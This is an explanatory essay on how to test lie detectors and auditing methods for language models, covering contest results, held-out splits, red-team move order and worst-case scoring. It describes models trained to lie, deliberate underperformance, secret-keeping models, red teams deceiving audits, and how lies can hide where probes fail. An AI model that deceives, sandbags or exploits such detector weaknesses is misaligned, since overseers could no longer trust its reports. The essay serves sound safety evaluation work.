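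Al Zami and colleagues' own detector shows more clearly how a ranking can reverse. It combines two directions in a model's activations, one from honest and deceptive role-play and the other from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can. Neither requires labelled lies. On Liars' Bench, the detector had a higher average AUROC than an ordinary supervised probe on all four models (0.906 against 0.778 on Llama). On the contest's hidden datasets, the detector averaged 0.657 and would have come 16th, while the supervised probe averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth.

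The researchers had added new roles to the role-play and created the second direction after an earlier version failed on the Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous questions, so that dataset was part of the design process. Overfitting could explain the reversal, but so could the change of models, because most of the contest's datasets came from models the researchers hadn't used before.

They had fixed the main version of their detector before reading any of the hidden conversations. That version ignored the text in which some models write out their reasoning, and it came 16th. With the reasoning included, the combined detector would have come seventh and the role-play direction alone third. If they had been free to choose a version afterwards, they could have reported third place.

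Designers can prove that a detector hasn't changed by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the detector's file. If anyone edits the file, the code changes. Al Zami and colleagues froze their test plan this way, and Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* gives the hash of the exact probe in the team's entry. This works only if the designers publish the hash before the hidden test begins.

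The validation scores suggest a small benefit from internal access, which the organisers had asked about. The two leading teams each scored only about 0.02 higher in the white-box track, and EleutherAI's white-box entry was mostly its black-box method with an extra signal. The black-box method had the trusted model answer the question itself, then rewrite the suspect model's reply as a list of plain claims and decide whether the reply was honest.

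This works well when the lies concern facts that both models know. To test how much shared knowledge alone helps a judge, EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same polite "I don't know". The replies contained no information about which were lies, but three judge models still detected the lies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small Qwen model could answer a question predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Within the questions the judge could answer, and within those it couldn't, its detection of lies was indistinguishable from chance.

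A method can therefore score well on a hidden test full of general-knowledge lies without detecting what the suspect believes. Such a method would be much less useful when the suspect knows more than its judge, the situation that motivates knowledge elicitation.

### Training on some kinds of lie and testing on others

Designers can create hidden cases from their own data by leaving out whole categories; an ordinary random split isn't enough. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses both kinds of split. Its training and test sets share no statements, so a probe can't succeed by remembering individual facts. Each probe is also tested on types of lie that were absent from its training data, to check whether it has learned something more general about lying.

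Hopkins and colleagues also split their data by type of lie, and their fine-tuned Gemma detectors did far worse on new types than on familiar ones. Each run used about 5,000 examples, but most of the improvement came within the first 400, and further training didn't close the gap. Combining more datasets didn't help either. On unfamiliar lies, the trained detectors barely beat the same models when they were only prompted.

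Detectors worked better on new lies that looked similar to the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, perhaps because both involve hiding an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Training on the text pictures and testing on the chess would therefore make a detector look more general than keeping both in the same set would. The researchers also created all the categories themselves, so even the held-out lies may resemble the training lies more than an outside red team's lies would.

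Qwen3-235B, a larger model given a simple prompt, had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning. This score may be due as much to the lies being easy to detect as to the detector's ability, since some came from prompts that explicitly told the model to lie.

Supervised probes show a similar gap. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on Llama for each of six datasets and tested each probe on all six. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset used for training and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were worse than chance. When they trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850. Broader training data helped these probes but not Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors. The two studies used different models, methods and lies, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

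EleutherAI saw the same problem during the contest. It trained more than ten kinds of linear probe, mostly on the organisers' development data. Many did well on that data but fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five fixed probes on a wider set of lies, and each ranked honest statements above lies on at least one dataset.

These failures matter most when other systems depend on the detector. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use a lie detector to decide which of a model's answers human experts should review during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the data it judged. A developer who relied on the 14% figure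 could therefore be badly wrong about a model that had started to lie in a new way.

### Who moves first

Aletheia's Quest had its red teams build their cases before the blue teams built their detectors. Neither side could respond to the other, though the red teams knew the methods already published. This design tests how well a detector handles problems that someone else devised. It also allows a fair comparison, because all the detectors face the same cases. But no one has looked for a new detector's particular faults, so a high score is little evidence of how well the detector would do against an opponent who had studied it.

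The red team can instead wait until the blue team has frozen its method, and build cases against it. This is closer to ARC's game of builder and breaker, except that the red team must produce a working case. The result shows how well a method resists an informed opponent with a given budget. The budget should be reported too, since surviving ten attempts is much less impressive than surviving ten thousand. Methods are harder to compare this way, because each one faces different cases and a low score may reflect a more skilful red team.

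If the two sides alternate, testers can also find out whether a repair lasts. The blue team studies a failure and changes its method, and the red team looks for another. But whichever side moves last has an advantage, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which side that was. If the blue team moves last, it can tune its method to the latest cases. A red team in that position may exploit a weakness that the blue team could have fixed in an afternoon.

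In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) ran a short alternating game on models that keep secrets. An AI model played the red team, with a description of the auditing method and up to 100 scored attempts per run. For some of the methods, an automated blue team then responded to the red team's best results without access to the correct answers. The red team made every method it faced less accurate, and the blue team's response did not restore the lost accuracy. The final scores came from a separate set of questions that neither team had used to choose its moves.

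A red team can overfit too, so testers need separate questions to score the case it selects. Suppose it builds 100 cases of 400 questions each, all equally hard for a detector, and reports the one on which the detector scores lowest. By luck alone, that score will be about 0.06 too low. To correct this, testers can generate new questions for the chosen case by the same method and report only the score on those.

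The blue team's repairs need to be tested on new cases for a similar reason. If the blue team has seen the professor who endorses wrong answers, it can remove professors from the prompts and get a perfect score on the old items. New items with the same professor would not reveal this, but items with a dentist who endorses wrong answers might. A few items with entirely different distractions would also show whether the repair had made the method worse elsewhere.

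EleutherAI proposes a version of alternating play for future contests, with a new round every two weeks and the winning methods published after each. It found the month-long contest isolating and learned more from a short conversation with SAIN afterwards than from the previous two weeks of work. Shorter rounds would spread good ideas faster but also use up hidden cases faster. Splitting the contest's ten hidden datasets over three rounds would have left only three or four for each. Replacing them is expensive, as the datasets cost up to $243,000 if all nine red teams received the full amount, almost five times the $50,000 in prizes for the blue teams.

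### Secret cases and open ones

Keeping cases secret protects the test but also hides the testers' mistakes. Labeling mistakes are common because it is so hard to establish what a model believes. Outsiders can't check the labels of a dataset they haven't seen, or notice that it contains a shortcut. EleutherAI could tell from the scores that Iris was too easy, but without the conversations it could only guess at the reason.

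The organisers of Aletheia's Quest planned to keep the red teams' datasets private only until the contest ended, and the rules required every submission to be open source. This openness has already helped reveal a possible flaw in the contest. While scoring their detector on the hidden datasets, Al Zami and colleagues found that a late fix to the contest's software had left it unclear whether the official white-box data for the Qwen models fine-tuned to lie came from those models or from the original model. If it came from the original, white-box detectors were reading the activations of a model that had never learned to tell those lies, and the contest would underestimate what internal access can add. Al Zami and colleagues couldn't settle this, and they had to leave out two of the ten datasets because the fine-tuned models were still restricted.

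Researchers can also use other people's open data as a hidden test, as long as they don't use the data while designing their method. Cooney and colleagues released their datasets, models and detectors. Al Zami and colleagues then used 2,228 of the released Llama answers as a held-out test. These answers were given under system prompts that appeared nowhere else in Al Zami and colleagues' work. Their combined detector had an AUROC of 0.960 on this test, slightly below the supervised probe's 0.971. Readers have to trust that designers set such data aside, which is one reason to register the plan in advance. The data also become less useful as a hidden test with each study that uses them.

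Contests can hide the test cases permanently and publish the methods. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, teams submitted code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The organisers ran the code on responses they have never released, and the ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Others can therefore build on the methods but can't check the data. Teams also received a score for every submission, so the scores could leak information about the hidden responses, as with Iris and Notus.

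A better compromise would be to publish each batch of cases after one use, along with the recipe that produced it, and score the next methods on a new batch. Outsiders could then find errors in the old cases before the same errors spoiled too many new ones. But publishing a recipe makes it easier to prepare for the next batch, so some new cases should come from unpublished recipes.

### AI agents as designers

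AI agents can now try far more methods than a person could. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but each fault had a score that the agents could improve. In knowledge elicitation, the only available scores come from cases with known answers, and agents will get very good at whatever raises those scores.

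EleutherAI's contest entry came from this kind of search. In about a month, two researchers and their agents produced and tested around 290 detector modules. If all of them had been useless, the best would have seemed about 57% accurate on 400 balanced statements, only slightly more than the best of 100 would have. Trying more variants therefore does little harm if the designer only picks the winner, but the voting trick can make 290 useless detectors seem about 75% accurate. Agents that keep combining whatever worked before are doing something closer to the voting trick than to picking one winner at the end.

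EleutherAI wrote down hypotheses before most of its submissions and used those submissions to test them, instead of chasing the highest score. The two researchers worked on separate branches so that they wouldn't settle on the same idea too early. They also assembled their own test collection of 6,168 examples from 28 sources to check whether improvements on the leaderboard carried over to other kinds of lie. Such a collection is a good defence at first, but it becomes another visible test set once agents start using it to choose between methods.

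One advantage agents have over human designers is that they can keep a complete record of what they tried. People forget prompts they abandoned after a glance at the results and rarely count them as attempts. With a full log, testers can rerun the whole search on shuffled labels and see how high it scores when there is nothing to find.

Agents could also build test cases for the red team, which would make new ones much easier to produce. But each case needs evidence of what the model believed, and that is harder to produce than the questions.

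## Worst-case and average scores

Testers usually summarise the scores from a test's many cases in one number. The ranking of methods may depend on how testers calculate that number.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose a method scores *s*ₖ on case *k*, for *k* = 1 to *K*. The average is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

which estimates how well the method would do on a case picked at random from this collection. Users whose data resemble some cases more than others should give those cases more weight, but few users know what the weights should be.

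The worst-case score is

$$s_{\min} = \min_k s_k$$

This is the score to plan for if the data resemble one of the cases and the user can't tell which.

The largest shortfall compares each score with that case's ceiling, *c*ₖ:

$$\max_k\,(c_k - s_k)$$

The largest shortfall is the widest gap, across all cases, between a method's score and the ceiling, which is the highest score the available information allows. It may not occur on the case with the lowest score. Suppose a method scores 0.55 on one case with a ceiling of 0.57, and 0.70 on a second with a ceiling of 0.95. The worst-case score is 0.55, from the first case, but the largest shortfall is 0.25, from the second. Designers should work on the second case, because the method can gain at most 0.02 on the first. A user whose data resemble the first case still gets a score of only 0.55.

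The per-item worst case is stricter. The red team writes *V* versions of each of *N* questions, perhaps a plain one, one with stray punctuation and one where a professor endorses a wrong answer. Let *a*ᵢᵥ be 1 if the method judges version *v* of question *i* correctly, and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_v a_{iv}$$

The per-item worst-case score is the share of questions on which an opponent who can choose the version can't cause an error. Suppose there are 100 questions, each in three versions, and the method makes ten errors on each version. Its average accuracy and its lowest accuracy on any version are both 90%. If the errors fall on the same ten questions each time, the per-item worst-case score is also 90%. If they fall on thirty different questions, it is 70%.

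The per-item worst-case score also drops as the red team adds versions, even if the new ones are no harder. If a method has an independent 98% chance of being right on each version of a question, it has only a 36% chance of being right on all 50 versions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, describes the same effect in attacks on chatbots. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In one experiment the chapter cites, researchers used no special attack and sampled 50 answers to each harmful prompt from a Llama 2 model at a very random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. A per-item worst-case score therefore means little unless the testers also report how many versions or tries they allowed.

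Research on image classifiers made worst-case scoring common in the 2010s. A classifier counts as robust on an image only if no pixel change within a small, fixed limit makes it wrong. Researchers can't try every change, so they usually report accuracy under the strongest attack they have, which may be higher than the true worst-case accuracy. For text, it is harder to say which changes count as small.

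Worst-group accuracy comes instead from the study of classifiers that do well on average by relying on shortcuts. Testers divide the data into known groups, such as photographs of seabirds over land and over water, and report the lowest group's accuracy. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) removes the need to name the groups. It uses the worst performance over all subgroups that are defined by chosen variables and make up at least a fraction α of the data. In its example of patients taking the drug warfarin, the smallest group of interest was 5% of the patients, so setting α to 5% covers every group of similar size. Testers can also search for the smallest α at which the worst performance is still acceptable. But all these subgroups come from the population in the data, whereas a red team can invent a distraction that no existing dataset contains.

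### The contest scores recomputed

The choice of summary statistic matters in Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection contest that ranked detectors by average AUROC. EleutherAI published the scores of six baseline detectors and its own final methods on both validation sets, Iris and Notus, for suspect models from three families. The table below adds a last column showing the lowest score in each row.

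| Detector | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Notus: Nemotron | Notus: Qwen | Notus: Gemma | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.758 | 0.526 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.548 | 0.617 | 0.464 | 0.644 | 0.464 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.479 |
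| Unrelated questions | 0.530 | 0.445 | 0.786 | 0.511 | 0.639 | 0.494 | 0.567 | 0.445 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.338 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.617 | 0.472 | 0.513 | 0.472 |
| EleutherAI's black-box method | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 | 0.926 | 0.859 |
| EleutherAI's white-box method | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.871 |

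Ranked by average score, the mean probe is the second-best baseline and self-evaluation is the worst. Ranked by minimum score, self-evaluation is third, ahead of the mean probe (0.472 versus 0.464).

That reversal is noise. Each score comes from 400 conversations. If half of them contain lies, the AUROC of a detector that guesses has a standard error of about 0.029, more than three times the gap between the two minima. A detector that guessed in all six columns would typically have a lowest score of about 0.46. Both minima are close to that, so they can't show which detector is better.

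On average, the mean probe scores 0.13 higher than self-evaluation, about eight times the standard error of the difference. But nearly all of that advantage comes from Qwen and Gemma on Iris. On Notus alone, the mean probe averages 0.54 and self-evaluation 0.52, which is too close to tell which is better. A user whose data resembled the Qwen conversations in Iris would have good reason to choose the mean probe, but a user who knew nothing about their data could rely on neither method.

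EleutherAI's white-box method doesn't have this problem. Its lowest score, 0.871, is higher than any baseline's average, so it beats the baselines on both worst-case and average scores. Its worst case isn't clearly better than that of the black-box method, whose lowest score is 0.859, because each of these scores has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The team also tuned both methods on these validation sets, so neither minimum comes from a hidden case.

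The contest's hidden datasets show another weakness of the minimum. One dataset consists of conversations from Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden roles and bluffing. According to Al Zami and colleagues, no white-box entry scored above 0.610 on it, while about one in forty random directions scored above 0.625. The top entry averaged 0.868 over eight hidden datasets, but its worst-case score was therefore no higher than 0.610.

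When every method fails on the same case, worst-case scores hide how the methods differ on the others. Al Zami and colleagues' supervised probe scored 0.505 on the bluffing game and their role-play direction scored 0.491, so their minimums are nearly the same. Without the game, the probe's minimum is 0.766 and the direction's is 0.604. Testers could estimate a ceiling for the game by training a probe on correct labels from it. If that probe scored only about 0.6, the activations it reads would hold little information about who is lying, and testers would have reason to set the case aside.

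### Averages that cancel

An average can also hide opposite results on different models. The unrelated-questions classifier and the Did-You-Lie probe have almost the same average in the contest table, 0.567 and 0.565. But on Iris, the Did-You-Lie probe ranks lies well for Qwen (0.854), while for Gemma it tends to rank honest answers as more likely to be lies than the lies themselves (0.338). The Gemma score is more than five standard errors below 0.5, so chance can't explain it. The unrelated-questions classifier has no reversal that large.

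A detector that guesses wastes the time of reviewers who act on its scores. One that ranks answers backwards is worse, because it sends the honest answers for review and leaves the lies unreviewed.

Averaging over faults can also hide a fault that got worse. In the consistency-training experiments, five of the methods, on average, made reward hacking and emergent misalignment less common in the smaller models but made sycophancy more common. The average of the three changes is an improvement of about two percentage points.

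### When AUROC and balanced accuracy disagree

The choice of measure can change the result as much as the choice between average and minimum. On Qwen's Iris conversations, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, no better than guessing. For Gemma, its AUROC was 0.338, but its balanced accuracy was also 0.500. The cut-off was in the wrong place for both models, so balanced accuracy did not distinguish a useful ranking from a reversed one.

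A method's worst case can depend on the metric. EleutherAI's black-box method did worst on Gemma's Notus conversations by AUROC (0.859, against 0.872 for Qwen's), but worst on Qwen's by balanced accuracy (0.732, against 0.795 for Gemma's). The contest ranked its leaderboard by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC, so teams had to change what they were optimising.

Al Zami and colleagues found a more extreme example in lies about hazardous knowledge. A supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on these lies, but it flagged none of the 139 when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. It helped to set a separate cut-off for each dataset, chosen to flag 1% of the honest answers. Even then, none of the six detectors tested this way caught half of the lies on any model, averaged over its datasets.

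AUROC is the better measure if people will review the most suspicious answers first, because only the order matters. If a system will block answers automatically, its users need to know how many lies it catches and how many honest answers it blocks at the cut-off they will use. Al Zami and colleagues recommend reporting both the ranking and the results at a fixed cut-off.

### Why the lowest score is usually too low

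The lowest of many noisy scores usually falls below its true value by chance. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 0.80 on each of 20 cases, and each case has 400 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The lowest of 20 independent scores is typically about 1.9 standard errors below the true value, so the testers will see a worst case of about 0.76 even though the method is equally accurate on every case.

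This table gives the typical lowest score when the true accuracy is 0.80 everywhere:

| Number of cases | 100 items each | 400 items each | 1,600 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A method's minimum score tends to fall as it is tested on more cases, which penalises designers who test thoroughly. Comparing two methods by their minimum scores is fair only if both were tested on the same cases. The bias mostly disappears when one case is much harder than the others. If the true accuracy is 0.60 on one case and 0.80 on the other 19, the hard case will almost always have the lowest score, and that score will be close to 0.60.

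Cases with few examples are the most likely to score lowest by chance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) explains that the variance of a group's score is usually inversely proportional to the group's size. In its medical data, almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. The precision of AUROC depends separately on the number of true items and the number of false items, so having few of either makes the score less reliable. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on two small models with 200 trivia questions each, but the models answered only 12 and 5 of them correctly. The confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. A simple word-overlap baseline ranked first on one model and third on the other, and was statistically tied with the more elaborate detectors on both.

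The best remedy is to retest the lowest-scoring case on new items, as with a case that a red team has picked for its low score. If the method has no weak case, the new score will average 0.80 instead of 0.76. The retest may slightly overstate the worst-case score, because a case that isn't really the worst may have scored lowest in the original test through bad luck.

If new items are expensive, testers can choose the worst case using half of the items and score it on the other half. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) uses the same kind of split for the opposite problem, a best score that is too high because researchers picked it from many. It chooses the question that best detects a fault on one half of the items, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over 20 random splits. It keeps items built from the same source in the same half, because otherwise a near-copy of a test item could influence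 the choice.

Testers should also give an interval for every score. With 400 items and an accuracy of 0.80, a 95% interval for one case extends about 0.04 either way. For 95% confidence that all 20 intervals contain their true values, each has to extend about 0.06. An observed minimum of 0.76 then has an interval from 0.70 to 0.82, which includes the true accuracy of 0.80. The usual formula for AUROC intervals is unreliable for small groups. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, switches to another formula when a group has 50 samples or fewer, or when the AUROC is exactly 1.

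Publishing the score on every case takes almost no extra work and lets readers compute whichever summary they need. EleutherAI summarized its six columns only with averages, but it also published the columns, so anyone can work out the minima and see that most are close to chance. A user can also look up the case that most resembles their own data.

### Why a clean record gives no failure rate

Suppose a method passes all 60 of its test cases. If those cases were a random sample of the situations where people will use it, we could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of them. A method that failed in 5% would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing all 60.

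This calculation doesn't work for constructed cases, because red teams don't choose them at random. Cadenza Labs asked the contest's red teams for lies that existing detectors would find difficult, which should make failures more common in the test than in ordinary use. But Cooney and colleagues point out that a red team can use only lies it can prove are lies, which should make failures less common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the failure rate in the test could be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

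The cases are also related to one another. The contest table's six columns come from only two validation sets and three model families. We may learn little more about other recipes from sixty cases made by one recipe than from five.

Random sampling works within a case. If testers draw 400 questions from one recipe, the interval around the score applies to further questions from that recipe. Adding questions narrows that interval but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other recipes. Al Zami and colleagues note that their intervals cover only the choice of test items. Each of their models had three to five benchmark datasets, so a single dataset could determine the result for a whole model.

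The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends that testers first write a specification that lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of items for each, the range of difficulty and the scoring rule. Without one, nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks the test covered. The chapter compares fifty testers who spend an hour each on many kinds of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. The fifty will try more kinds of attack and the five will find harder ones, so a method that survives one group may still fail against attacks that the other would have found.

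A specification also lets testers do some limited random sampling. They could list 30 distractions, 20 subjects and 5 models and draw 60 of the 3,000 combinations at random. A perfect record would support a claim about all 3,000 combinations, though still not about real use. UK AISI reported in November 2026 that the way testers select attacks can make evaluations of AI monitors misleading and undermine claims that the monitors are reliable.

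### Should a method have to succeed in the worst case?

ARC's game of builder and breaker applies the strictest standard, since one possible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse several distinct reasons to assume the worst.

The strongest reason to use worst-case scores in knowledge elicitation is that a model's lies may be concentrated where a probe fails. If the model lies only there, the probe's accuracy elsewhere gives no protection. This can happen without deliberate planning. If developers reward answers that the probe scores as true, training will favour false answers that the probe accepts.

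Another reason to consider the worst case is that it is often much easier to reason about than a realistic one, as a reader's comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out. It is perhaps the second-simplest assumption, after the assumption that the problem never comes up. That is a good reason to use worst cases when thinking through a proposal, but it isn't evidence that the worst case will happen.

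Shlegeris later said he had once felt some disdain for any technique that would fail in some conceivable situation. He credits his colleague Ryan Greenblatt with the more practical view that the blue team should list all the techniques it could use and study the limits of each in detail. It shouldn't dismiss a technique just because it won't work for arbitrarily capable models. There are many such techniques, and together they may be fairly strong.

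Shlegeris still wants red teams to search for the worst failure they can produce, but with the model and tasks that a developer is about to use. He expects that when developers have dangerously powerful models, safety researchers will mostly measure and improve how techniques perform on those models, and will extrapolate much less than they do today. He and ARC therefore disagree more about which cases the minimum should cover than about whether to use averages or minimums. ARC includes every model that someone can coherently describe, while Shlegeris would include the models that a capable red team can train.

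The narrower set is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it depends heavily on the red team. If the model can mislead the probe in a way the red team couldn't find, the measured minimum will be too high. ARC's standard doesn't have that weakness, but it gives little help in choosing between methods when all of them have counterexamples.

A sensible compromise is to set a higher bar for relying on a method alone than for continuing to develop it. The score of 0.610 on the bluffing game is a good reason not to rely on any of the contest's white-box detectors alone to catch lies of that kind, but not a reason to discard a detector that averages 0.868 and could work alongside others.

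Combining detectors helps more when they miss different lies. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest answers, and a reviewer checks anything that at least one of them flags. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of the lies, but the reviewer must also check about 14% of the honest answers. If they all miss the same lies, the combination still misses 30%. An opponent who knows about all three will look for lies that none of them catches, so the red team should attack the combination as well as each detector.
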